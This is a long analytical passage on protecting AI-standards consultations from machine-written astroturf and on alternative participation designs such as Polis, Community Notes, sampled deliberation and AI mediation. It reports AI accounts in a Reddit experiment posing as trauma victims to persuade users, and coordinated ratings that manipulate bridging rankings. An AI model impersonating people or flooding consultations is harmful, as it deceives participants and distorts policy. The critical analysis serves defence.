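Older fakes often repeated the same text, so software could group them. Jensen's team developed a way to find duplicates with more than 90% accuracy, then found that a chatbot could write 10,000 different comments in a couple of minutes, at any length and for any position. Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020) describes an earlier test in which a student named Weiss submitted machine-written comments to a federal website. The site eventually blocked one of his internet addresses but didn't detect the others, and people couldn't tell his comments from the rest.

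The best-known recent campaign targeted the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California. In June 2025 its board considered rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. More than 20,000 comments opposed the rules, and the board rejected them seven to five. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that a public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, a software company, to deliver the emailed comments. CiviClick calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that Government Technology republished.

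The district's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed authors, and at least three said they hadn't written to the district, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reported in March that state lawmakers had also asked for an investigation.

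These reports are good evidence of an organised campaign with at least a few false signatures. They don't establish how many of the 20,000 people had agreed to take part, or how much of the text AI wrote. Planning Magazine says more cautiously that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails. It's also uncertain whether the emails decided the vote, although one member changing sides would have produced a tie.

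A case from July 2026 shows how hard it is to prove fraud even when the pattern is obvious. The ATF, the federal agency that regulates firearms, had proposed requiring transgender gun buyers to list their sex assigned at birth. On 20 July only 5.1% of the comments supported the rule, but within 72 hours 54% did. The Advocate's *Trump's proposed anti-trans gun rule suddenly had thousands of new supporters*, an investigation by the news site Assigned Media, found 2,072 comments built from the same formula: a phrase such as "I applaud", one or two adjectives, a word for the policy, and sometimes a closing phrase. These made up 96% of all supportive comments.

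Apart from the first few comments, each opening phrase appeared between 145 and 150 times. These counts fit a program working through its options in rotation. They are too even for the random choice that the article compares them to, since independent random choices among about 14 openings would typically leave each count about a dozen away from the average. The program could have posted the comments itself, or a campaign website could have used it to give each real supporter the next version of the text. Assigned Media accepts that real people might have submitted the comments. Nothing shows that a language model wrote them either, since very simple software can swap words in a template.

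Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026).

None of these cases comes from a consultation on AI policy, though similar cases may have occurred there. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) started with 13,698 comments from AI-related US dockets and removed exact and near duplicates, among other submissions, before analysing the rest. Organised campaigns may therefore already affect AI consultations, but duplicates don't show whether a person or a machine wrote the original. Whether anyone has used a machine-written campaign to influence an AI safety standard is still an open question.

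### AI accounts inside a discussion

Unlike a fake comment in a docket, a fake account in a forum can reply to people, win their trust and change what they write next. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested this on r/changemyview, a Reddit group where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without telling the users. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used software to guess the other person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

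The group's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and told their members in April 2025. The researchers' draft paper reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones, and that no user had said they suspected AI wrote them. After strong criticism, the researchers decided not to publish the paper, so the persuasion figures should be read with caution. The experiment did show that such accounts can pass as people for months in an actively moderated forum. The group's rules already banned undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers posted them anyway.

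Invented experiences are the most worrying for a standards body, because first-hand reports are the main thing it gains from people without technical training. An AI account could claim to be a nurse who had seen a hospital's system give its warnings too late, and the post would appear relevant, well reasoned and new to the drafter. ACUS likewise notes that a false name on a docket comment does more damage when the commenter claims first-hand knowledge. A false argument about a testing method is easier to deal with, because a specialist can check it without knowing who made it.

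### What happens when honest people use AI?

Machine-written text can also distort the input even when nobody intends to deceive. Spangher and colleagues asked language models how proposed US rules should change, and compared the answers with claims in real comments from people. Only 18–30% of the AI feedback matched a human comment. The models covered a wide range of issues but lacked the specific details, citations and personal experience that people provided. Most models also agreed more with government and industry commenters than with labour unions. In some tests, they agreed with as many as 68% of government commenters' claims, and with as few as 26% of unions' claims. Asking the models to adopt different personas didn't remove the skew.

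If many participants in a forum asked a chatbot what to think of a draft, the drafter might see broad agreement that came mostly from the chatbot. The quality of the advice would suffer too, because a chatbot's general remarks would give the drafter no wording to adopt. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies often use what commenters give them. When the researchers matched comments to changes in final rules, 11–26% had their wording adopted directly, depending on whether the agency had modified a provision or added one.

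Using a language model to write comments is less worrying when people already know what they want to say. A study in Big Data & Society (2026) had participants draft public comments with and without a language model. The model made writing easier for participants at every level of education, and raters judged the assisted comments to be of higher quality, but it didn't improve participants' understanding of the policy. A host that judged comments by their polish could therefore overestimate how well commenters understood the draft.

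A forum has good reasons not to ban machine help with writing. Someone who writes little English could describe a problem in their own language and have software translate it. A person who can't type might dictate a few rough sentences and ask for a readable version, and someone with dyslexia might want help with spelling. All of them would be describing their own experience, which the drafter would probably not hear about otherwise. LessWrong rejects posts that seem machine-written, which may suit a site for practised writers, but a standards body has more to lose from turning these people away.

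### Do fake and duplicated comments drive people away?

*Public Segmentation and the Impact of AI Use in E-Rulemaking* (Andreu Perez, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether duplicate comments discourage other people from commenting. Its two experiments, with 149 and 250 US citizens, used what Jensen describes as a replica of Regulations.gov, the US government's main comment site. The researchers showed all participants a shortened version of a real gun-control proposal, then randomly assigned them to read either only unique comments or a set that included repeated ones from both sides, and asked how willing they were to use the site.

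The duplicates had no significant effect on people's willingness to use the site, which depended on how strongly they already felt about gun control. In the first experiment, the most engaged group scored 3.71 out of 5 for willingness, compared with 2.19 for the least engaged, whether or not they had seen duplicates. The researchers had also expected duplicates to reduce engaged people's trust in the agency, but this did not happen.

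In slides about what appear to be the same experiments, Jensen reports that duplicates discouraged people who were aware of the issue but not among the most engaged. The published results don't show this, and they deserve more weight because they include the statistical tests. The experiments could still have missed a small effect, since only 32 people in the first and 51 in the second belonged to the most engaged group. They also measured intentions and used duplicates, not varied AI comments or accounts that argue back. They give some reassurance about form letters, but hardly any about a forum where people suspect that a machine is replying to them.

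In the second experiment, participants also learned that employees, AI, or both would review the comments. The method of review had no significant effect by itself. Jensen reports that in two later experiments, on immigration and transgender rights, people trusted the agency most when employees reviewed the comments.

### Why detectors accuse so many people

Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts, 100 of them written by machines. A detector catches 90% of the machine-written posts and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It flags 90 machine-written posts, misses 10, and flags 45 of the 900 human posts. A third of the 135 flagged posts were written by people.

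As with a filter for abusive comments, a larger share of the detector's flags are wrong when machine-written posts are rare. If machines wrote only 10 of the 1,000 posts, the same detector would flag 9 of them and about 50 human posts. A host therefore can't judge a flag by the detector's advertised accuracy alone.

The mistakes may also fall more heavily on some people than on others. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found that detectors systematically mistook writing by non-native English speakers for AI text, because it tended to use a narrower range of expressions. Suppose that non-native speakers wrote 100 of the 900 human posts, and the detector wrongly flags 25% of theirs but only 2.5% of everyone else's. It then wrongly flags 25 posts by non-native speakers and 20 by everyone else. The overall error rate is still 5%, but non-native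 speakers receive more than half of the false accusations after writing only one-ninth of the human posts.

Detectors are more useful for estimating how much machine-written text a forum contains. In the example, the detector flagged 13.5% of all posts. If *p* is the true machine-written share and the error rates are known, then 0.135 = 0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.10. The host learns, without accusing anybody, that about a tenth of the posts are machine-written. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* finds that judgements about single texts are unreliable and develops a more sophisticated way to estimate the share across many texts. A host could use such an estimate to decide whether the problem justifies stronger measures, but not to identify which posts to remove.

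### What each response stops, and whom it excludes

| Response | What it stops | What it misses | Whom it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Invented people and most stolen names | Real people whom a campaign pays | Critics who fear their employer; people without suitable documents |
| Proof of personhood | One operator running many accounts | Real people who post a campaign's text | People who can't or won't enrol |
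| Rate limits | Floods from one account | Floods from many accounts | A careful reader with many separate corrections |
| Disclosure of AI text | Undeclared use by people who follow rules | Anyone willing to lie | Few people, unless readers dismiss whatever carries a label |
| Grouping duplicates | Repetition that inflates the count | Texts that software has reworded | Nobody, if staff keep personal additions |
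| Judging arguments without counting them | Influence through numbers alone | Invented facts and experiences | Nobody, though bare opinions carry less weight |

A host can check identity more or less strictly. Requiring a working email address is easy for participants but stops only careless fakers, since a campaign can create addresses. Asking for an official document is much more effective, but also much more likely to deter an engineer who wants to report a problem at work. Jensen calls this a direct trade-off between access and assurance. Checking identity privately, as a forum could also do with conflicts of interest, deters fewer people, but they have to trust the host with their documents.

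Proof of personhood is meant to avoid that trade-off. An issuer checks once that someone is a distinct human, then gives them a credential that lets them open one account without revealing their name. This is stronger than a CAPTCHA, the test visitors take to show they are human, because one person can pass a CAPTCHA many times. But real people can still lend their accounts to a campaign. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes operations in which a central organiser uses AI to write posts and real users merely approve them. Producing the text takes almost no effort, so the organiser mainly needs people to post it. A personhood check would make those people more valuable to the organiser without making their posts more independent. Whether this is wrong depends mainly on what the organiser hides. Users who approve a text may sincerely agree with it, as people who sign a form letter do, but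 readers can't see that one organisation decided what they would all say.

Spot checks take less work than verifying everyone. The California air district discovered the disputed signatures by contacting a few people. If half of the names in a campaign were false, the chance that ten randomly chosen signatories would all be genuine would be 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000. Some people won't reply, and those who do may not be typical, so a host should report how many it contacted and how many answered. Spot checks work better on stolen names than on invented ones, because a real person can object. ACUS also recommends that agencies let people report comments in their name and have them removed or made anonymous, even after the deadline.

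A forum could let people use AI to translate, dictate and edit their posts, but ask them to say when it supplied the substance and hold them responsible for the accuracy. Moderators could then ask what happened, when, and which part of the draft would have prevented it, as Regulation Room's moderators asked everybody. Someone who used AI only to express their own experience can usually answer these questions, but a well-run AI account can too. An important claim about an incident therefore needs confirmation from another source, such as a second report or a document the person shares privately.

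Committees also have to group posts differently, because software that looks for shared wording won't connect 500 differently worded versions of one argument. They can sort posts by argument, using the same list of separate points that limits the influence of frequent posters, and a language model can help staff do this. At least seven US federal agencies report using AI tools to analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. A model might merge an unusual correction with a common complaint that resembles it, so someone still has to read a sample from each group and every post that fits none.

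A standards body can judge arguments without counting them, which removes most of the reward for a campaign like Broadband for America's and excludes no one. But it still has to review the arguments. An opponent could use a chatbot to post 200 different objections to a draft, each plausible enough to need an hour of an engineer's time. Even if all 200 were wrong, reviewing them could delay the standard by more than a month.

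## Which other designs reduce these problems, and at what cost?

In an open thread, anyone can write as much as they like, and the drafter's staff have to make sense of it all. A host can instead have people vote on short statements, rank contributions higher when opponents agree on them, invite a sample of the public, let an AI system mediate, or publish a reply to every objection. Voting, ranking, sampling and AI mediation can all give quieter people more weight, but they handle technical detail poorly. Published replies handle it much better but do little to bring in new people.

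In two of the examples below, AI companies asked members of the public how chatbots should behave. Neither example was about revising a standard. The rest of the evidence comes from fact-checking on social media, discussions of British politics, laboratory tasks and web standards.

### Voting on short statements

Polis is an online tool that lets people vote on each other's statements but not reply to them. A consultation has five steps:

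1. The host asks a question and adds a few "seed" statements as examples.
2. Each participant sees one statement at a time and votes to agree, disagree or pass.
3. Participants can add statements of their own, which other people then vote on.
4. Software places people who vote alike close together on a map and divides them into groups.
5. The host looks for statements that every group supports.

This design directly limits some kinds of domination. A serial commenter can't wear others down with replies, and someone who submits fifty statements still has only one vote on each.

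In the best-known use of Polis in AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public in 2023 to help write a "constitution", the list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They screened out anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

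The participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. A standards forum could use the same rule, since it makes people read what others have said before they write.

Moderators dropped or merged about three-quarters of the statements, leaving 275. They removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, insulting, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. Where they could, they reworded statements instead, for example changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

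Some of the moderators' decisions about relevance were debatable. They excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because training on a constitution couldn't give the model that ability. The exclusion was reasonable for their purpose, but a body writing a standard on incident reporting might have found that statement one of the most useful. Moderators using Polis don't have to manage arguments, but they have a great deal of power over what people can vote on.

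To choose among the remaining statements, Huang and colleagues used a score called group-aware consensus. With two groups, A and B, the formula is:

score = (share of A who agree) × (share of B who agree)

Suppose group A has 700 people and group B has 300. If 95% of A and 40% of B agree with a statement, it has 785 supporters and scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement that 75% of each group supports has only 750 supporters but scores 0.56, so it ranks higher. The project's cut-off was about 0.72, which a statement could reach with 85% support in both groups. Huang and colleagues chose this cut-off only so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

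They then merged similar statements by hand so that an idea suggested by two people wouldn't count twice. Three people did this independently, then settled their differences by discussion.

The two constitutions shared roughly half of their concepts. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on adapting to people with disabilities, which is fairly good evidence that the public contributed something Anthropic's list lacked. Anthropic says it later added a principle on disability rights from this research to Claude 3's constitution. The experimental model trained on the public's principles also showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well at language and mathematics.

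*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose govern the model. The score prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, but it protects only the groups that the software finds, and it found just two. If 5% of each group rely on screen readers and want something that nobody else has thought about, they are outvoted in both groups.

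Participants voted on each principle separately, which creates another problem for standards. They could support both free speech and the removal of harmful content without saying which should take priority, and Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model. A standard has to settle them, because a company needs to know what to do when two requirements conflict.

The main drawback is the staff time these consultations take. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that understanding the results properly takes dozens of hours per consultation and some knowledge of statistics. Recruiting participants and persuading decision-makers to use the results take more time. The paper adds that such consultations are too often one-off experiments. These admissions are more believable because one co-author works for Remesh, which makes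 a similar tool.

Anthropic's project was also safer from fake accounts than an open consultation, because a survey company supplied the participants. If anyone could register, a campaign with enough accounts to form its own group could defeat any statement by voting against it, because the groups' scores are multiplied together and one score near zero brings the product close to zero.

### Ranking by agreement between opponents

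Bridging-based ranking can also work without a fixed set of groups. The largest example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers rate each other's notes as helpful or unhelpful. The platform originally used majority rule, but in March 2022 it began to require support from people with different points of view (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

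Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the model at the core of the system. It predicts how a person will rate a note, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

predicted rating = global mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The global mean is the average rating across the platform. The rater term is higher for people who call most notes helpful. The software infers the two viewpoint factors from past ratings, without data on anyone's politics. If a rater's factor and a note's factor have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The note term is the approval that the other terms don't account for, and X normally shows a note to the public only if its note term is above 0.40.

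Suppose that half of the platform's users have a viewpoint of +1 and half have −1, that the global mean is 0.2, and that all rater terms are zero. A hundred people rate each of two notes:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with viewpoint +1 | 80, all of whom find it helpful | 50, of whom 40 find it helpful |
| Raters with viewpoint −1 | 20, none of whom find it helpful | 50, of whom 30 find it helpful |
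| Total supporters | 80 | 70 |
| Average rating on each side | 1.0 and 0.0 | 0.8 and 0.6 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Note term | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For note A, the model has to predict 1.0 on one side and 0.0 on the other. It can do so with 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The note's viewpoint accounts for much of its support, and its note term is too low for publication. Note B needs 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8 and 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.6, so its note term is 0.5 and X publishes it, although it has ten fewer supporters. (The real calculation also pulls all the terms towards zero, to avoid reading too much into a few ratings.)

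In a standards forum, this would stop the employees of several large developers from pushing a comment to the top by themselves. But most comments might never get a verdict. In the January 2025 data that Selvam and colleagues analysed, only 7.9% of 1.85 million notes had the status "helpful", while 88.1% still needed more ratings. A forum with a hundred members would have far fewer ratings. The voting also takes time, as *Community Notes* (2025) points out, though this matters less for a draft open for two months than for a rumour that spreads in an afternoon. *Community Notes* also points out that bridging can't correct for omissions, so it wouldn't help with a risk that nobody has raised.

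X's model places everyone on a single line, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) examines whether this discards a second kind of disagreement. People can divide in more than one way over AI standards. Charities and large developers may usually disagree, so their shared support for an expensive test would look like a success for bridging. But if small developers can't afford the test, the system has missed the disagreement the drafter most needed to know about.

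Bridging makes manipulation harder than it is with ordinary votes, because an organiser can't rely on numbers alone, but manipulation is still possible. Selvam and colleagues estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold, by making it look as if opponents agreed. This is a worst case, since they tested only the core formula, without X's extra defences against coordinated accounts. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, and they report that X has since added protection against this kind of attack. A small standards body could easily copy the published formula, but it would struggle to maintain the defences.

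### Asking a sample of the public

In sampled deliberation, the organiser decides whom to invite, so nobody can gain influence by turning up more often. Participants typically answer a survey before and after the discussion, which shows how much their views changed.

Meta tried this for generative AI in 2023 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. More than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should interact with people and advise them. According to Broxmeyer, who worked on governance at Meta, a majority came to accept chatbots that behave like humans, provided users know about it. A majority also thought chatbots should be able to use past conversations to improve their answers, on the same condition, and support for this grew during the discussions. On some questions, views shifted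 by as much as 20.5%.

Broxmeyer takes these shifts as a sign that people understood the proposals better. That is possible, but people also change their minds when the information they receive favours one side, or when they want to agree with the group. Comparing participants with similar people who hadn't taken part would at least have shown how much opinion moved without the event.

Broxmeyer also doesn't explain who chose the questions, which matters because Meta builds chatbots and has a stake in the answers. Asking whether a chatbot may remember conversations "as long as people are informed" invites a different answer from asking whether the company should keep them at all. Randomly chosen participants are hard to lobby beforehand, but whoever writes the questions and the briefing can still steer the result.

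It is also unclear whether the forum changed anything. Broxmeyer wrote that Meta's teams were reviewing the findings, which could help them plan future work, but didn't name a decision that the forum had changed. Meta planned to hold a similar forum in several more countries, which would show whether people elsewhere hold similar views but wouldn't tie the results to a decision. A standards body could do better by naming the clause in question beforehand and promising to explain publicly if it departs from the participants' advice.

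Sampled deliberation is expensive because the organiser has to find participants, prepare the information and run the discussions. It also takes a lot of effort from the participants. It makes most sense for the few questions in a standard that depend on values, such as how much risk to the public a developer may accept. A random sample of 1,500 people would probably include very few who could improve a method for testing neural networks.

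### Letting AI mediate

Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, tries to write a statement that everyone in a group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question, the procedure took about 15 minutes:

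1. About five people each wrote a short opinion in private.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the software used these predictions to hold a simulated election.
4. The participants ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote private criticisms of the winner.
5. The machine revised the statement, and the participants voted again.

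In 75 groups, the researchers compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, and participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time. But the mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show how the machine would compare with an experienced facilitator.

Groups also became less divided. The gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question grew by about eight points on average, equivalent to four people in every hundred moving from the smaller side to the larger one. In a separate experiment, people only read and rated each other's opinions, and agreement didn't change. But those people couldn't reply to each other either, so the machine has not been compared with a real discussion, which is what a community forum offers.

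The criticism step seems to have helped minorities. People on the smaller side made up 29% of their groups on average. The first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. This is encouraging because ordinary AI summaries of public comments tend to under-represent minority views, according to *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). A drafter who uses a model to summarise comments should let the commenters correct the summary, as Regulation Room did with its human-written ones.

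In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández criticises the machine for overvaluing agreement and for keeping participants apart, so that they only produce and rate opinions. He also objects that a language model proposed the questions, although the researchers screened them. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it.

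For a standard, the main risk of seeking agreement is vague wording. Developers and campaigners could all endorse a sentence saying companies should make "reasonable efforts" to test their models, yet disagree completely about what it requires. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) accept that the machine might produce short, bland statements in large groups. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the statements in stages. The published experiments used groups of no more than five, so this is still only a proposal.

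The machine that writes the summaries doesn't check facts either. If three engineers are wrong about what a test measures and one is right, it may write a clear summary that repeats the majority's mistake.

A newer experiment is more relevant to technical work because the groups had to find a correct answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person had some information that the others lacked, and nobody could identify the best candidate without the others' information. An AI facilitator, which didn't know the answer either, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and suggested alternatives when a group agreed too quickly. It wrote to everyone together in some groups and to each person privately in others.

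Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose correctly. With either kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5%). When the facilitator wrote to everyone, members also shared more facts that only they knew about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 instead of 1.7. A standards forum is also supposed to combine its members' knowledge.

However, the facilitator didn't make participation more equal. The most talkative members wrote about the same share of the words with or without it. The participants also had an incentive to cooperate, since they earned a bonus only if all three chose the best candidate. A company that would lose money from a new requirement has no such incentive to share what it knows. The study compared the facilitator only with having none, so a trained person might have done as well or better.

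Participants may not notice whether a facilitator helps. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups allocating money to charity had the same average satisfaction, 4.5, with or without an AI facilitator. A host will therefore learn very little about whether a facilitator helps by asking people if they enjoyed the discussion. People may also resist AI mediation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) contrasts the optimism about it with a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, though they judged the idea of using AI for various tasks and not its actual output.

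AI mediators also leave participants with a lot to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes AI representatives that would deliberate on people's behalf, but there is good reason to be wary of this. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reviewed 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. The agents were as polite as people and gave reasons as well, but their initial views were only about a third as diverse as those in the human assemblies. The agents also moved further apart as they deliberated, whereas people tend to move closer together. Asking the agents to play different characters didn't fix this. A standards body that consulted such agents might get a polite discussion that leaves out most of the relevant disagreement.

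### Publishing a reply to every objection

The drafter can publish a table that lists each objection, what they decided and why. This works with docket comments, forum posts or both.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) working group for CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, for example, publishes lists called "dispositions of comments". Each entry summarises a comment, links to the original message and the group's response, and gives an outcome such as accepted, rejected or out of scope. Entries can also record whether the commenter was satisfied with the response. Someone who thinks browser companies get their way too often can check by counting the outcomes of their comments.

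NIST published no such record for its misuse guidelines. In a table, the conflicting requests from the Harvard network and the software association might have appeared like this (the decisions and reasons are invented):

| Passage | Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice 2.1 | Define acceptable risk thresholds more closely | Partly accepted | No reliable measure exists yet, but developers should publish how they set their thresholds |
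| Practice 2.1 | Label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance exists | Rejected | Developers can already follow the practice by explaining their judgement |

Both groups would then have known what happened to their advice, and either could have challenged the reason in the next comment period. It would also have been much easier to check the AI Alliance's claim that NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

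A public table of requests and the drafter's decisions makes capture easier to detect, because anyone can compare how often the drafter accepts requests from companies, charities and individuals. A higher acceptance rate doesn't prove capture, since one group may make better requests. If the drafter leaves out requests made in private meetings, a new clause may also appear with no explanation.

Published replies may also encourage more people to comment, since a table of replies to comments on the previous draft is good evidence that somebody reads them. But people who have never heard of the standard won't see the table, and nobody seems to have measured whether such tables lead to more comments or better standards.

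The work of replying to comments grows with the number of separate points they make. At 15 minutes each, replying to the roughly 1,400 comments on NIST's AI cybersecurity profile would take about 350 hours, or nearly nine weeks for one full-time employee. Grouping comments that make the same point would save much of that time, but it wouldn't help if machines wrote many different objections.

Grouping can also hide an unusual objection. To address this, the Anthropic project published the statements without participants' names and explained how the team had merged them. A standards body could link every entry to the original comments, so people can object if a summary misrepresents what they wrote.

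### How the designs compare

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above, most of which comes from outside AI standards. A standards body can combine designs, for instance by asking a sample of the public about acceptable risk and publishing replies to technical comments.

| Design | Silence | Domination | Capture | Fakes | Cost | Technical detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement voting | Voting is easy, but the host still has to recruit people | Good protection, with one vote per person on each statement | Depends on who moderates and writes the seed statements | Weak if anyone can register | Moderate: dozens of staff hours, plus recruitment | Poor: a single sentence can't describe a test |
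| Bridging-based ranking | Poor in small forums, where most posts get too few ratings | Good protection against a one-sided majority | Some protection, but it can miss a second line of disagreement | Better than ordinary votes, but coordinated accounts can still succeed | Moderate, or high with proper defences | Poor: it can bury a correction that few people understand |
| Sampled deliberation | Good: the organiser invites people who wouldn't have come | Good if someone runs the discussions well | Lobbyists can't join, but the organiser controls the questions | Strong protection | High | Poor for test methods, good for questions of value |
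| AI mediation | Can prompt quiet members, but doesn't recruit anyone | Mixed: equal votes in the Habermas Machine, but no more equal talk with a facilitator | Depends on who runs and instructs the model | No protection by itself | Low per group, plus the cost of checking the output | Promising in one laboratory task, untested on standards |
| Published replies | Gives people a reason to comment, but doesn't reach newcomers | Good protection if repeated points share one entry | Makes influence visible, but doesn't prevent it | Removes the reward for volume, but not for invented facts | Moderate to high, depending on the number of separate points | Good |
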